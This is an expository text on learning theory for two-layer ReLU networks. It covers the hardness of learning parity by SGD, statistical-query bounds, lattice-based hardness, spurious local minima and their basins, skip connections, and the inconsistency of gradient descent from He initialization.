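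With five bits and two hidden positions (the set S), the slope of the loss is −0.1875 for the two weights in S and +0.0625 for the other three, so one gradient step raises the weights in S and lowers the rest. With 99 bits and four hidden positions, the slopes have magnitudes of about 0.0004 for weights in S and 0.00001 for the others, and telling them apart takes millions of examples. In general, about d^(k−1) examples are enough for d bits and k hidden positions, up to logarithmic factors.

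A single neuron can't represent parity, but Barak and colleagues extended the idea to prove that a two-layer ReLU network of width somewhat above 2ᵏ learns parity on any subset of k inputs by SGD with about dᵏ examples per step. The theorem assumes starting weights of 1 and −1 in a particular symmetric pattern, an even k, and an odd d that is large compared with k⁴.

Their experiments succeeded under much looser conditions. They used 10, 20 and 30 bits, hidden subsets of k = 2, 3 and 4 positions, and batches of 1 to 1,024 fresh examples. They tried fifteen kinds of network, including two-layer ReLU networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000. They counted a combination as a success if, at the best of four step sizes, at least five of 25 SGD runs reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 inputs within 100,000 steps. Every combination met this lenient standard, except ReLU networks of width exactly k trained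 with batches smaller than 16.

The number of steps grew like d^O(k), a power of d whose exponent is proportional to k, and the exponent was larger on larger problems. This growth rate is close to the best that a broad class of algorithms can achieve.

During most of a run the error stayed at chance level, and then it fell suddenly. SGD did not appear to be searching at random for the right subset. A random search would succeed most often at the very start, but none of a million runs finished near the start. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights, not on which examples SGD drew. The weights of the hidden positions were growing all along, but too slowly at first to affect the error. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't show whether a run is about to succeed or has no prospect of success in any practical time.

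With 40 bits and three hidden positions, widening the network shortened the time to success only up to a point. In the two-point example, by contrast, each additional neuron halved the failure rate. When SGD reused a small training set, the networks could fit every training example long before they predicted new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking.

### Statistical queries

The argument for parity used little about gradients except that they are averages. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns introduced the statistical-query model of learning, which isolates this feature. A statistical-query algorithm chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives some number within a tolerance τ of the average of q over the distribution. It has no access to individual examples. Since n examples estimate an average to within about 1/√n, a tolerance of τ corresponds to about 1/τ² examples.

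Gradient descent on the population squared loss fits this model if we allow for errors in the gradient, because each entry of the gradient is an average of (f(x) − y)·gⱼ(x), up to scaling. It needs only correlational queries, which return the average of y·h(x) for some function h. When the labels are 1 and −1, correlational queries are as powerful as general ones, since any q(x, y) equals a(x) + y·b(x) for some functions a and b. For other labels, a general query can return more, such as how often y exceeds 3.

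Parseval's identity gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed to learn parity in this model. The answer to a correlational query h is the Fourier coefficient of h at S. The squares of h's coefficients sum to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² subsets have a coefficient larger than τ. For all the others, 0 is an acceptable answer, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, that is at most a million of the 10³⁰ subsets, so finding S takes about 10²⁴ queries. For a hidden subset of k positions, the same count gives the bound that SGD nearly matched in the experiments of Barak and colleagues.

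Gaussian elimination is not a statistical-query algorithm, because it uses each example exactly and doesn't average.

### SGD can imitate any efficient learner

SGD with one example per step doesn't average gradients over examples. Each gradient is (f(x) − y) times the gradient of f(x) with respect to the weights, so anyone who knows the weights and x can work out y. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, point out that a suitable algorithm can use gradients on random inputs to reconstruct the subset of input bits that defines the parity, so the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does not prove that SGD fails on parity.

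They then proved that SGD is a universal learner. If some algorithm can learn a class of targets from examples in polynomial time, then SGD can also learn it in polynomially many steps, given a suitable network of polynomial size and starting weights that can be computed in polynomial time without knowing the target. The network is in effect a computer. The updates store the examples in some of the weights, and the rest of the network runs the learning algorithm on them. *Provable limitations of deep learning* had stated the special case of random parities as a belief in 2018.

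SGD can learn parity on a network that can run Gaussian elimination. Full-batch gradient descent, which averages over all the data, cannot do this if its gradients contain a modest amount of noise, whatever the network and the starting weights. In 2021 Abbe, Eran Malach and co-workers showed that SGD can imitate any learner that works from examples if its gradients are precise enough for the batch size, but can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm if they are too coarse.

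No theorem can therefore show that SGD fails on parity for every network and every set of starting weights, so any such result has to restrict the network, the starting weights or the precision. But universality tells us little about ordinary training. As with universal approximation, the proof shows that a suitable network exists, but here the designer has to know a successful learning algorithm beforehand and build it into the network, and a two-layer ReLU network with random starting weights contains no such algorithm.

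### Gaussian inputs

Parity might look like a peculiarity of bit strings, but two-layer networks with smoothly distributed inputs can behave in the same way. Consider the four-neuron function

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|,

where each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs. It is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so it is a continuous version of parity on two bits. For an even number k of hidden coordinates, the corresponding network has 2ᵏ neurons, one for each pattern w of k signs:

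f_S(x) = sum over w of (product of the signs in w) · ReLU(w·x_S),

where x_S stands for the hidden coordinates of x.

Reversing the sign of one hidden coordinate reverses the sign of f_S but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. Two of these networks with different sets of hidden coordinates are therefore uncorrelated, for the same reason as two parities. The general bound applies, with the number of possible subsets in place of 2ᵈ. With 100 inputs and 64 neurons, k is 6 and there are about 1.2 billion subsets, so the informative part of the gradient is typically no more than 3 × 10⁻⁵ G. If the width grows in proportion to d, k grows like the logarithm of d and the number of subsets grows faster than any power of d.

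In 2020, Surbhi Goel and co-workers used a family of this kind to prove lower bounds for gradient descent on two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs, and Ilias Diakonikolas and co-workers proved bounds of the same type. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) summarises the two results as showing that, if the width grows with d, correlational statistical-query algorithms, including gradient descent on squared loss, fail to learn some two-layer networks in polynomial time, even without noise in the labels.

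These proofs choose worst-case hidden weights, so they don't show that every such network is hard to learn. Most efficient algorithms with a guarantee for Gaussian inputs assume some condition on the teacher's weights, such as linear independence. The four-neuron function above violates linear independence, since its weight vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) all lie in one plane.

High-frequency periodic targets cause the same difficulty. For Gaussian inputs, Shamir studied targets ψ(v·x), where ψ is periodic and v is a hidden vector of length r. The variance of the gradient over the choice of v, which measures how much the gradient depends on v, shrinks exponentially as r and the input dimension d both grow. For example, if the target is cos(v·x) and r = 10, two such waves whose directions differ by 30 degrees have a correlation of about one in a million, and for perpendicular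 directions it is about 10⁻⁴³. In high dimension, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to the hidden one, so a student neuron gets no useful signal until it already points almost the right way.

Barron's constant for cos(v·x) is only r, so networks of modest size approximate these functions well. For targets that depend on one direction but vary more slowly, the information exponent measures how weak the signal is at the start of training.

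### Hardness for every efficient algorithm

Lower bounds for correlational queries leave room for cleverer methods, which are known to do better on several related problems. Li and colleagues closed most of that room. They assume Gaussian inputs and labels

y = f(x) + ξ,

where f is a two-layer ReLU network and ξ is Gaussian noise. The noise can be as small as one likes, as long as its size is at least 1 over some fixed power of d. The learner may return any function it can compute, not only a network, and it only has to beat the best constant guess by 1 over some power of d. Li and colleagues proved that if a polynomial-time algorithm could do even this for all networks somewhat wider than √(d log d), there would be an efficient quantum algorithm for a problem about lattices that cryptographers believe to be hard.

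A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of d given vectors, which form a regular grid of points that may be very skewed. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether the shortest nonzero vector in the lattice is shorter than a given length t or at least α times as long as t. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for a factor α that grows polynomially with d. The most widely known polynomial-time method for finding short vectors, published by Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász in 1982, guarantees only a vector within a factor exponential in d of the shortest length.

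The link to neural networks runs through a smooth relative of noisy parity called continuous learning with errors, or CLWE. There is a hidden direction w of length 1. Each sample consists of a Gaussian x and the number

z = γ(w·x) + a little noise, modulo 1,

so z keeps only the part after the decimal point. The task is to distinguish such samples from pairs in which z is random and unrelated to x. Joan Bruna and co-workers proved in 2021 that, for γ of at least 2√d, an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP.

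Li and colleagues turn these samples into training data in the following way:

- Apply to z a triangle wave φ with period 1, which goes up and down between −¼ and ¼. Because φ repeats, the whole-number part that z has lost makes no difference, and φ(z) is close to φ(γ(w·x)).
- Add fresh Gaussian noise, slightly larger than the noise already there. This hides the remaining discrepancy, so the result is almost indistinguishable from φ(γ(w·x)) + ξ.
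- Replace φ by a ReLU network. On an interval from −R to R, a zigzag of 4R + 2 ReLUs equals the triangle wave exactly, much as the zigzag in s equals parity. A Gaussian input falls outside the interval so rarely that the learner won't notice.

For d = 100, γ is 20, and R = 80 covers four standard deviations with 322 neurons.

We run the supposed learner on these data and test its output on fresh samples. The output beats a constant guess if z came from a hidden direction, but if z was random, no function of x can do so by more than chance. Any successful learner therefore solves CLWE, and through it GapSVP.

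Here the inputs are ordinary Gaussian samples and the student can be any width, whereas the NP-hardness of finding the best weights concerns specially designed data sets and a student of fixed width. Over-parameterisation therefore does not remove the difficulty. The hidden direction is random, so the hardness isn't confined to a few directions. The target is unusual, however, because for d = 100 it completes a full cycle whenever the input moves by 0.05 along the hidden direction, a twentieth of a standard deviation. The theorem does not cover targets that change slowly, such as a single ReLU neuron, which is learnable in polynomial time.

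Noise is essential to the proof, as it was for parity. When the noise is exponentially small, a method based on the algorithm of Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász learns a single cosine neuron, but like Gaussian elimination for parity, it fails with more noise. Li and colleagues leave open whether something similar works for all two-layer networks. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves hardness without noise in two related cases, networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs and networks with one hidden layer on uniformly random bits. The proofs assume that learning with rounding, a problem closely related to the lattice problems but with rounding in place of noise, has no efficient solution.

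### The lattice assumption in December 2026

GapSVP could turn out to be easier than cryptographers believe, and there have been several attempts to show this. In April 2024 Yilei Chen posted a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP with a polynomial approximation factor, which, if correct, would have removed the basis of the theorem. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, reports that Chen withdrew the claim within days because of a bug. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that by mid-August three cryptographers had proved that Simon's algorithm cannot work, even if its analysis is repaired.

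On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an AI model, that solves certain lattice problems much faster than before. It applies to structured lattices, whose extra algebraic symmetry makes cryptographic systems more efficient. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that earlier practical attacks in effect ignored this structure, while the new algorithm exploits it. Its running time is quasi-polynomial (slightly more than polynomial), at n^O(log n), where n measures the size of the structured blocks.

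GapSVP concerns general lattices, which lack such symmetry. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers who received Anthropic's results in advance, states in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no improvement in quantum attacks on the mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices. The group also reports that some of the other findings strengthen the theoretical basis of those systems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes the generic lattice problems as "apparently still standing". The slightly subexponential attacks from the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also concern structured lattices.

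The theorem of Li and colleagues also rests on the hardness of ordinary learning with errors, because CLWE is at least as hard as that problem. Two-layer networks would therefore remain hard to learn even if someone found a fast algorithm for GapSVP, as long as learning with errors stayed hard. In learning with errors, each sample is a linear equation modulo q in a hidden vector of whole numbers, with a small error. With q = 2 this would be noisy parity, and unstructured cryptographic systems rely on the problem with a larger q.

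If someone extended Anthropic's algorithm to all lattices with the same running time, the theorem would still rule out polynomial-time learners, because n^O(log n) is more than polynomial. But it would no longer give a reason to think that learning takes much longer than n^O(log n).

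## Local minima in the loss of two-layer ReLU networks

Gradient descent fails on parity because the loss is almost flat, and the lattice-based hardness result needs a target that oscillates very fast. Many targets have neither problem. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian and the teacher is a sum of a few ReLU neurons that point in perpendicular directions. The gradient of the loss then carries plenty of information about the teacher, and a student of the same width can match the teacher exactly. Training can still fail if the loss has spurious local minima.

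Even a single neuron can have many spurious minima on some finite data sets, as Safran and Shamir recall. Theorists therefore chose Gaussian inputs and realisable labels, which rule out odd data and a student network that is too small as explanations for a spurious minimum.

### Computing the loss without data

Let the student have m neurons with weight vectors wᵢ and the teacher k neurons with weight vectors vⱼ. There are no biases and all output weights are 1. The loss is

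L = ½ E[(ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₘ·x) − ReLU(v₁·x) − … − ReLU(vₖ·x))²].

If we expand the square, every term is the expected product of two ReLU neurons, for which there is a closed formula:

E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(v·x)] = |w||v| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π,

where θ is the angle between w and v in radians. Only the part of x in the plane of w and v matters. Within that plane x is equally likely to point in any direction, and its squared length averages 2. Both neurons are on when x points into an arc of size π − θ, and integrating the product of two cosines over that arc gives the formula. For vectors of length 1 the result is ½ if they are parallel, 1/2π ≈ 0.16 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they are opposite, because opposite neurons are never on together.

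A computer can therefore evaluate the population loss and its gradient from lengths and angles alone, without any examples.

For the teacher ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), a student that outputs zero has loss ½(½ + ½ + 2 × 0.159) = 0.659. If both student neurons lie on the diagonal halfway between the two teacher neurons, the lowest possible loss is 0.089, reached when their lengths add up to 1.511. If the two neurons are turned 20 degrees away from the diagonal in opposite directions, with their lengths adjusted, the loss drops to 0.056, and at 45 degrees they match the teacher.

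Li and colleagues rule out spurious minima for two ReLU neurons, with teacher angles up to 90 degrees and nonzero student weights, by listing every stationary point in this setting. The point on the diagonal is one of them. In another, both student neurons point backwards along the diagonal with a total length of 0.097, and the loss is 0.657, hardly better than outputting zero. Another has one neuron pointing each way along the diagonal, and in another the two neurons tilt symmetrically out of the teacher's plane. The loss curves downwards in some direction at each of these points. The result settles a 2017 conjecture by Yuandong Tian for these angles.

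### Spurious minima with six or more neurons

Safran and Shamir studied a teacher network with k orthonormal weight vectors and a student network of the same width. They proved that the loss has spurious local minima for every k from 6 to 20. For smaller k, gradient descent always seemed to reach the global minimum.

Nobody knows a formula for the stationary points, so they let gradient descent find a candidate and then proved that a true minimum lies close by. Suppose that at the candidate the gradient has length at most ε, that the loss curves upwards by at least λ in every direction, and that its third derivatives are at most B nearby. At a distance t from the candidate, the loss is then higher than at the candidate by at least

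−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6.

If ε is small enough, this is positive for some t. The loss everywhere on a small sphere around the candidate is then higher than at the candidate itself, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. The loss there is well above zero, so the minimum is spurious. A computer checked these bounds for each width using arithmetic that allows no rounding errors. The theorem stops at width 20 because the checks stopped there.

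The result also holds when the input dimension exceeds k, since one can pad the weights with zeros. The minima remain under small changes to the teacher, so its weight vectors need not be exactly perpendicular. Random directions in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so almost all teachers of these widths have these minima when the input dimension is large.

In the smallest example of such a minimum, with k = 6, five student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron, with weight 0.99 on its coordinate. The sixth has weight −0.60 on the remaining coordinate, so it points away from the remaining teacher neuron. The other five each have weight 0.31 on that coordinate.

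The following identity explains why this arrangement is stable:

ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

A two-layer ReLU network is the sum of an absolute-value part, which is even, and a linear part, which is odd. With Gaussian inputs the two parts don't interact, so Zimmermann and colleagues write the loss as the loss of the absolute-value part plus ⅛|Σwᵢ − Σvⱼ|², where the wᵢ are the student's weights and the vⱼ are the teacher's. Reversing a neuron leaves |w·x| unchanged, so the sixth neuron's wrong direction affects only the linear part. The other five neurons compensate by leaning, which brings the sum of the student weights to 0.94 on the neglected coordinate and 1.01 on each of the others, compared with 1 on all six for the teacher. Only about 0.0005 of the total loss of 0.025 comes from the linear part.

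If we reversed the sixth neuron and left the others leaning as they are, the sum on the neglected coordinate would jump to 2.14 and the loss would rise from 0.025 to about 0.31. The neurons would have to change together, and every small step in that direction raises the loss.

### How often training gets stuck

To see whether gradient descent finds these minima, Safran and Shamir ran it 1,000 times for each pair of widths up to 20. They started each run from random weights using Xavier initialisation, a common scheme in which each weight vector has a length of about 1. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum.

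| Teacher neurons | Same student width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0 |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0 |

When the teacher and student both had 20 neurons, 94% of runs got stuck. Adding one extra neuron to the student helped a great deal with small teachers but less with larger ones. With 19 teacher neurons and 20 student neurons, about half the runs got stuck. With two or more extra neurons, no run got stuck, but these runs cannot show whether two extra neurons are enough at larger widths.

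A network stuck at one of these minima has failed to find the teacher, but for many purposes its error is too small to notice. The variance of a teacher with k perpendicular neurons is about 0.34k, which is 2.05 for k = 6. The mean squared error at the spurious minimum is twice the loss, or 0.05, so the stuck network still explains about 97.5% of the variance. By the same calculation, a typical stuck network at width 20 explains about 99%.

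### One or two extra neurons

We can widen the student without changing its output by splitting one of its neurons into two parallel ones whose weights add up to the original. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) recounts a 2021 result by Itay Safran, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir. They proved that in this setting, if the weights satisfy a bound on their lengths, the split produces a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so the old spurious minimum becomes a saddle.

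That does not rule out new minima in the wider network. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, followed families of minima as the teacher width k grows, for k inputs and k perpendicular teacher neurons. They used the symmetry of these minima. In the six-neuron example, exchanging any two of the five well-matched pairs changes nothing, and the same pattern continues at every larger k. A small, fixed set of numbers therefore describes a minimum at any k, and those numbers can be expanded in powers of 1/√k or 1/k^¼.

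In the most symmetric family, each student neuron points almost opposite to its own teacher neuron. Adding one student neuron turns this family into saddles. The loss then curves downwards in exactly k − 1 of the k(k + 1) independent directions, which is 19 of 420 when k = 20.

The family with one odd neuron out, which Safran and Shamir found, still consists of minima with one extra neuron and becomes a family of saddles only with two. The loss at these points shrinks like 1/k, with a constant of ½ − 2/π² ≈ 0.30 at equal widths. The first extra neuron lowers it by about a tenth and the second hardly at all. So extra neurons help mainly by creating a descent direction from these points, while the loss at the points stays nearly the same. With one extra neuron, the smallest positive curvatures in the family are already close to zero, and Arjevani and Field argue that the region from which training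 reaches the minimum is shrinking fast. This would explain why one extra neuron cuts the failure rate so much without removing the minimum. Less symmetric families may need more than two extra neurons to become saddles.

Safran and Shamir's example with eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons is one of these remaining minima. Seven student neurons nearly match seven of the teacher neurons, and the other two point away from the eighth, with weights of −0.19 and −0.49 on its coordinate. These two are not parallel, so splitting a neuron of a narrower network cannot produce this minimum, and the theorem about splitting doesn't apply.

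### Families of minima by number of reversed neurons

Huang and colleagues classified the minima by the number of student neurons that point in the wrong direction. They replaced the weights with the overlaps between neurons, which are the dot products of the student weight vectors with each other and with the teacher's. With Gaussian inputs, the loss depends only on these overlaps, and gradient flow becomes a closed set of equations for them.

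When student and teacher have the same width, each number of reversed neurons has its own loss level, and every run ends at one of these levels. As in the six-neuron example, the aligned neurons change length and direction to compensate for the error of the reversed ones, and the gradient vanishes. More reversed neurons need more compensation, until the arrangement is no longer stable. Networks with the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope below zero, also develop reversed neurons. A few runs with the error function, an odd S-shaped activation, showed none. This fits the explanation, because an odd activation has no even part, which would stay the same when a neuron is reversed.

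They then solved the equations from 10,000 random starts for a teacher with 17 neurons. The table gives the share of runs that ended with each number of reversed neurons.

| Reversed neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
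| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0 |

The columns do not add up to 100% because some runs ended with more reversed neurons or did not settle.

With one extra neuron, no run ended with a single reversed neuron, but minima with two or more persisted. The apparent conflict with Arjevani and Field's theorem that the family with one odd neuron out survives may come only from how neurons are counted. In Safran and Shamir's example with nine student neurons, one teacher neuron goes unmatched but two student neurons point away from it. Huang and colleagues count student neurons, so their index for this example is two.

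The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. For gradient descent with 18 student neurons, the tables give the share of runs reaching the global minimum as 59.3%, 64.2% and 57.5%. With 19 student neurons, one table gives 99.6% and another 77.5%. The results also differ from Safran and Shamir's earlier experiments. When student and teacher both have 17 neurons, 87% of runs got stuck in this paper and 90% in theirs, but with one extra student neuron the figures are 37% and 21%. Extra neurons help a lot in all of these results.

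The extra neurons have to be able to change length. When Huang and colleagues fixed the length of every student neuron at 1 and used 19 of them, the lowest loss they found was about 0.355. The two extra neurons could not shrink to zero, so they added error even when the other 17 matched the teacher.

### A spurious minimum that persists at every width

The three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues keeps a spurious minimum however many neurons the student has.

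The teacher's neurons have length 1 and lie in the plane of the two inputs, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. A student with three neurons has a strict local minimum where its neurons have lengths of about 1.39, 1.00 and 0.60 and angles of 190, 320 and 65 degrees. Each student neuron points nearly opposite a different teacher neuron, between 170 and 175 degrees away. The closed formula gives a loss of about 0.0042, which converts to a mean squared error of 1.7% of the teacher's variance. Almost none of the loss comes from the linear part.

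To see what happens in a wider student, imagine adding a new neuron in direction u and slowly increasing its length from zero. Let g(u) be the slope of the loss as we do so:

g(u) = E[(f(x) − f*(x)) ReLU(u·x)],

where f is the student and f* the teacher. At a stationary point g is zero, and flat, in the direction of every student neuron. Now split a student neuron into two copies and turn them slightly in opposite directions. If g dips below zero on both sides of the neuron's direction, the loss falls. If g rises on both sides, the loss goes up, and the split network is still at a local minimum.

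g dips for the neurons at 190 and 320 degrees, so splitting either of them creates a direction in which the loss decreases. g rises for the neuron at 65 degrees, so we can split that neuron into any number of copies and stay at a spurious minimum. The proof first establishes rigorous bounds on the gradient and curvature around the three-neuron student, in the manner of Safran and Shamir, and then applies this splitting argument. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

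Zimmermann and colleagues prove that with two inputs, any stationary point with positive output weights has at most twice as many distinct student directions as the teacher has neurons. For this three-neuron teacher, a student with a thousand neurons can have at most six distinct directions, so many of its neurons must share these directions. They also prove, for any number of inputs, that at a local minimum with non-negative output weights every active student neuron lies in the space spanned by the teacher's neurons. Even at a poor local minimum of this kind, the active neurons therefore respond only to input directions that affect the teacher's output.

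### What a linear skip connection changes

A skip connection passes the input directly to the output, past the hidden layer. Here it adds a linear term b·x to the student, with b trained along with the other weights. For this kind of network a reversed neuron is harmless, because

ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z).

A student neuron pointing exactly opposite to a teacher neuron v gives the right function if the linear skip connection b supplies the missing term v·x. Without the skip connection, the other neurons have to supply that term, and their compensation maintains the spurious minima.

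Zimmermann and colleagues prove that, with a learned skip and any number of inputs, every local minimum is an exact fit if the teacher's output weights are positive, its neurons lie in a common plane, the student is at least as wide as the teacher, and the student's output weights at the minimum are nonnegative.

Once the skip connection absorbs the linear part, only the line through each neuron's weight vector matters. Lines through the origin of a plane can be ordered by angle. The proof shows that at a supposed spurious minimum there must be a teacher line between any two neighbouring student lines, so there are at most as many student lines as teacher lines. If the student is wider than the teacher, two of its neurons must then share a line, and turning them in opposite directions lowers the loss. Equal widths require a separate construction of a downhill direction, and verifying it is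 so intricate that the authors leave the full calculation to Lean.

The argument depends on the order of lines in a plane and doesn't carry over to more dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Safran and Shamir's teachers, whose perpendicular neurons span at least six dimensions, though Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the planar condition is unnecessary. It also doesn't rule out spurious minima where some of the student's output weights are negative. For finite samples, Zimmermann and colleagues have a weaker result about minima that are the lowest point within a fixed radius, and it requires inputs that are close enough to Gaussian.

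### Bad valleys and bad minima

Some results about wide networks concern valleys and do not contradict the persistent minimum, though they can sound as if they do. For a loss level c, the set of weight settings with loss at most c may consist of several disconnected pieces. A piece without a global minimum is a spurious valley, and any continuous path from it to a global minimum must rise above c. Luca Venturi, Afonso Bandeira and Joan Bruna studied when two-layer networks have no spurious valleys.

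A two-layer ReLU network with trainable biases and output weights has no spurious valleys in its training loss if the training inputs are distinct and there are at least as many neurons as examples. To prove this, we construct a path from any starting parameters to zero loss along which the loss never increases. Each neuron's outputs on the n examples form a column of n numbers.

- If the columns span all n dimensions, some choice of output weights fits every label. Move the output weights towards it in a straight line. The loss is convex in them, so it never rises on the way.
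- If the columns don't span all n dimensions, one of them is a combination of the others. Transfer that neuron's output weight to the others in the right proportions, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged.
- This neuron now has output weight zero, so we can change its hidden weights at no cost. Choose them so that its new column lies outside the span of the others, and start again.

Each round adds a dimension, so at most n rounds are needed.

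Gradient descent may not follow this path. In the two-point example, training stops on the flat floor of the trough, although moving along the floor leads to a way down. In a more extreme case, a network of a thousand neurons has biases so negative that every neuron is off on every example. The network then outputs zero, and no small change to its parameters affects the loss, so it is at a spurious local minimum unless the labels are all zero. A ReLU network trained on finite data can therefore be wide enough to have no bad valleys and still have bad local minima.

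The persistent minimum of Zimmermann and colleagues changes in the same way once the student has four neurons. With three neurons it is a strict minimum, so leaving it requires raising the loss. With four, two of the neurons are copies that share the direction of 65 degrees. Shifting all the weight from one copy to the other and then turning the empty copy to 240 degrees leaves the loss unchanged. Growing the empty copy then lowers the loss, because g is about −0.015 in that direction. A direction with negative g exists at every stationary point where the loss is positive, because the loss there equals minus half the sum of g over the teacher's neurons, so g must be negative for at least one of them.

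The theorem about valleys requires as many neurons as training examples, so 50,000 images would need 50,000 neurons. It does not apply to the population loss with Gaussian inputs, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. It also does not show that training is fast, because the loss can stay flat along most of a path on which it never rises.

### Whether training reaches the minimum

A minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at that minimum. A spurious minimum harms training only if random starting weights have a fair chance of falling in its basin. A proof that the minimum exists doesn't give this probability, but Safran and Shamir's training runs estimate it for one starting distribution and widths up to 20.

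Arjevani and Field prove that, when student and teacher have equal widths, the minima in which nearly every student neuron is reversed are genuine. Yet SGD from Xavier initialisation does not find them. Training starts at a higher loss than these minima, because the average loss at the random start grows in proportion to k, while theirs stays near ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18 however large k is. Training passes through their loss value on the way down and ends up elsewhere.

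This makes the theorem about one extra neuron less useful than it looks, because training already avoided the minima that the neuron removes. Training would reach the persistent minimum in the plane only if all the extra neurons ended up duplicating existing ones, in a direction where splitting doesn't help, and the construction doesn't estimate how often that happens. Finding out where training ends requires following the weights from their random start, which theorists have managed to do for a few simple data sets.

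## Proofs that gradient descent can end at a poor solution

In a ReLU network with a single input, neuron j bends the output at x = −bⱼ/wⱼ, so fitting a curved target requires putting the bends in the right places.

A common way to initialize the weights, due to Kaiming He and co-workers, sets every bias to zero, as TensorFlow and Keras do by default. All the bends then start at x = 0, and the network is linear on each side of zero. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, proved that for some data the bends very probably never reach the examples. The network then does one linear regression on the positive inputs and another on the negative ones, even if the target is far from linear.

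### Bends that never reach the data

Their smallest example has six points (x, y): (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). The best-fitting line for the three points on the left is y = 0, as it is for the three on the right. A network of width 5 can fit all six points exactly. But while every bend stays between −1 and 1, the network is a straight line over each group of three, so its mean squared error is at least 2, the error from always outputting zero.

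The network here includes a trainable constant c:

f(x) = c + a₁ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘReLU(wₘx + bₘ).

On the right, the network's line has slope Σaⱼwⱼ and intercept c + Σaⱼbⱼ, summing over the neurons with wⱼ > 0. Gradient descent corrects the slope much faster than the intercept. With one input, He's scheme gives the hidden weights a variance of 2 and the output weights a variance of 2/m. Each output weight adds wⱼ² to the rate at which the slope responds to an error. About m/2 neurons contribute, and their wⱼ² averages 2, so together they add about m. For the intercept, the biases together add only about 1 to the rate, and c adds another 1. Slope errors therefore die out in a time of order 1/m, while intercept errors take a time that doesn't shrink as the network widens.

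In the six-point example, the best intercepts and the starting ones are all zero, so only the slopes need correcting. The bends move only during this correction, which lasts for a time of 1/m. Each bias changes at a speed proportional to its neuron's output weight, which is about 1/√m, so it changes by about m^(−3/2) in total. A bend moves furthest if its hidden weight is tiny, but the smallest of m random weights is around 1/m, so even that neuron's bend moves only about 1/√m. In a wide network, this is much less than the distance to the nearest example.

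Once both lines fit as well as they can, the gradient is zero and training stops at a spurious local minimum. Extra neurons made failure rarer in the two-point example, but here they make it more likely, because the probability that any bend ever reaches a training example falls roughly like 1/√m.

A learning method is universally consistent if its population loss approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows, whatever the distribution of the data. Nearest-neighbour rules have this property, but Holzmüller and Steinwart showed that gradient descent from He initialization does not. In their main theorem, the width grows without limit as the sample size n grows, but no faster than n^(1−ε) for some fixed ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, this bound is about 250,000 neurons for a million examples. The approximation error goes to zero, but the population loss stays above the optimum by a fixed amount.

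The limit on the width comes from sampling noise. With n examples, the best-fitting intercepts miss zero by about 1/√n, and the proof needs this to be smaller than about 1/√m. The theorem also assumes that:

- no inputs lie near zero (a variant with a tighter limit on the width allows a few);
- the best line on each side passes through the origin, but the target is not itself straight on both sides;
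- the step size is at most a small constant divided by m.

It holds whenever training stops. For several inputs, the proof covers only data that lie on a line through the origin.

To check the theorem numerically, they drew m² examples at random from the six points, ran 10,000 trials for each setting and counted the trials in which a bend moved past −1 or 1. The share of such trials fell like 1/√m, even for narrow networks. SGD with batches of 16 behaved similarly when they stopped training once the loss on separate data no longer improved. They suspect that without this stopping rule, the noise in SGD's gradients could eventually move some bends past −1 or 1. *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks* (Holzmüller, 2019), the master's thesis behind the paper, reports the effect for widths from 16 to 2,048.

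The failure also appeared with two inputs. The data were 33 points on 11 rays from the origin, with label −2 at distance 1 and label 1 at distances 0.9 and 1.1. As the width grew from 128 to 8,192, a bend reached an example less often, though more often than with one input. Even when a bend reached an example, the loss often stayed no lower than that of a separate straight-line fit on each ray.

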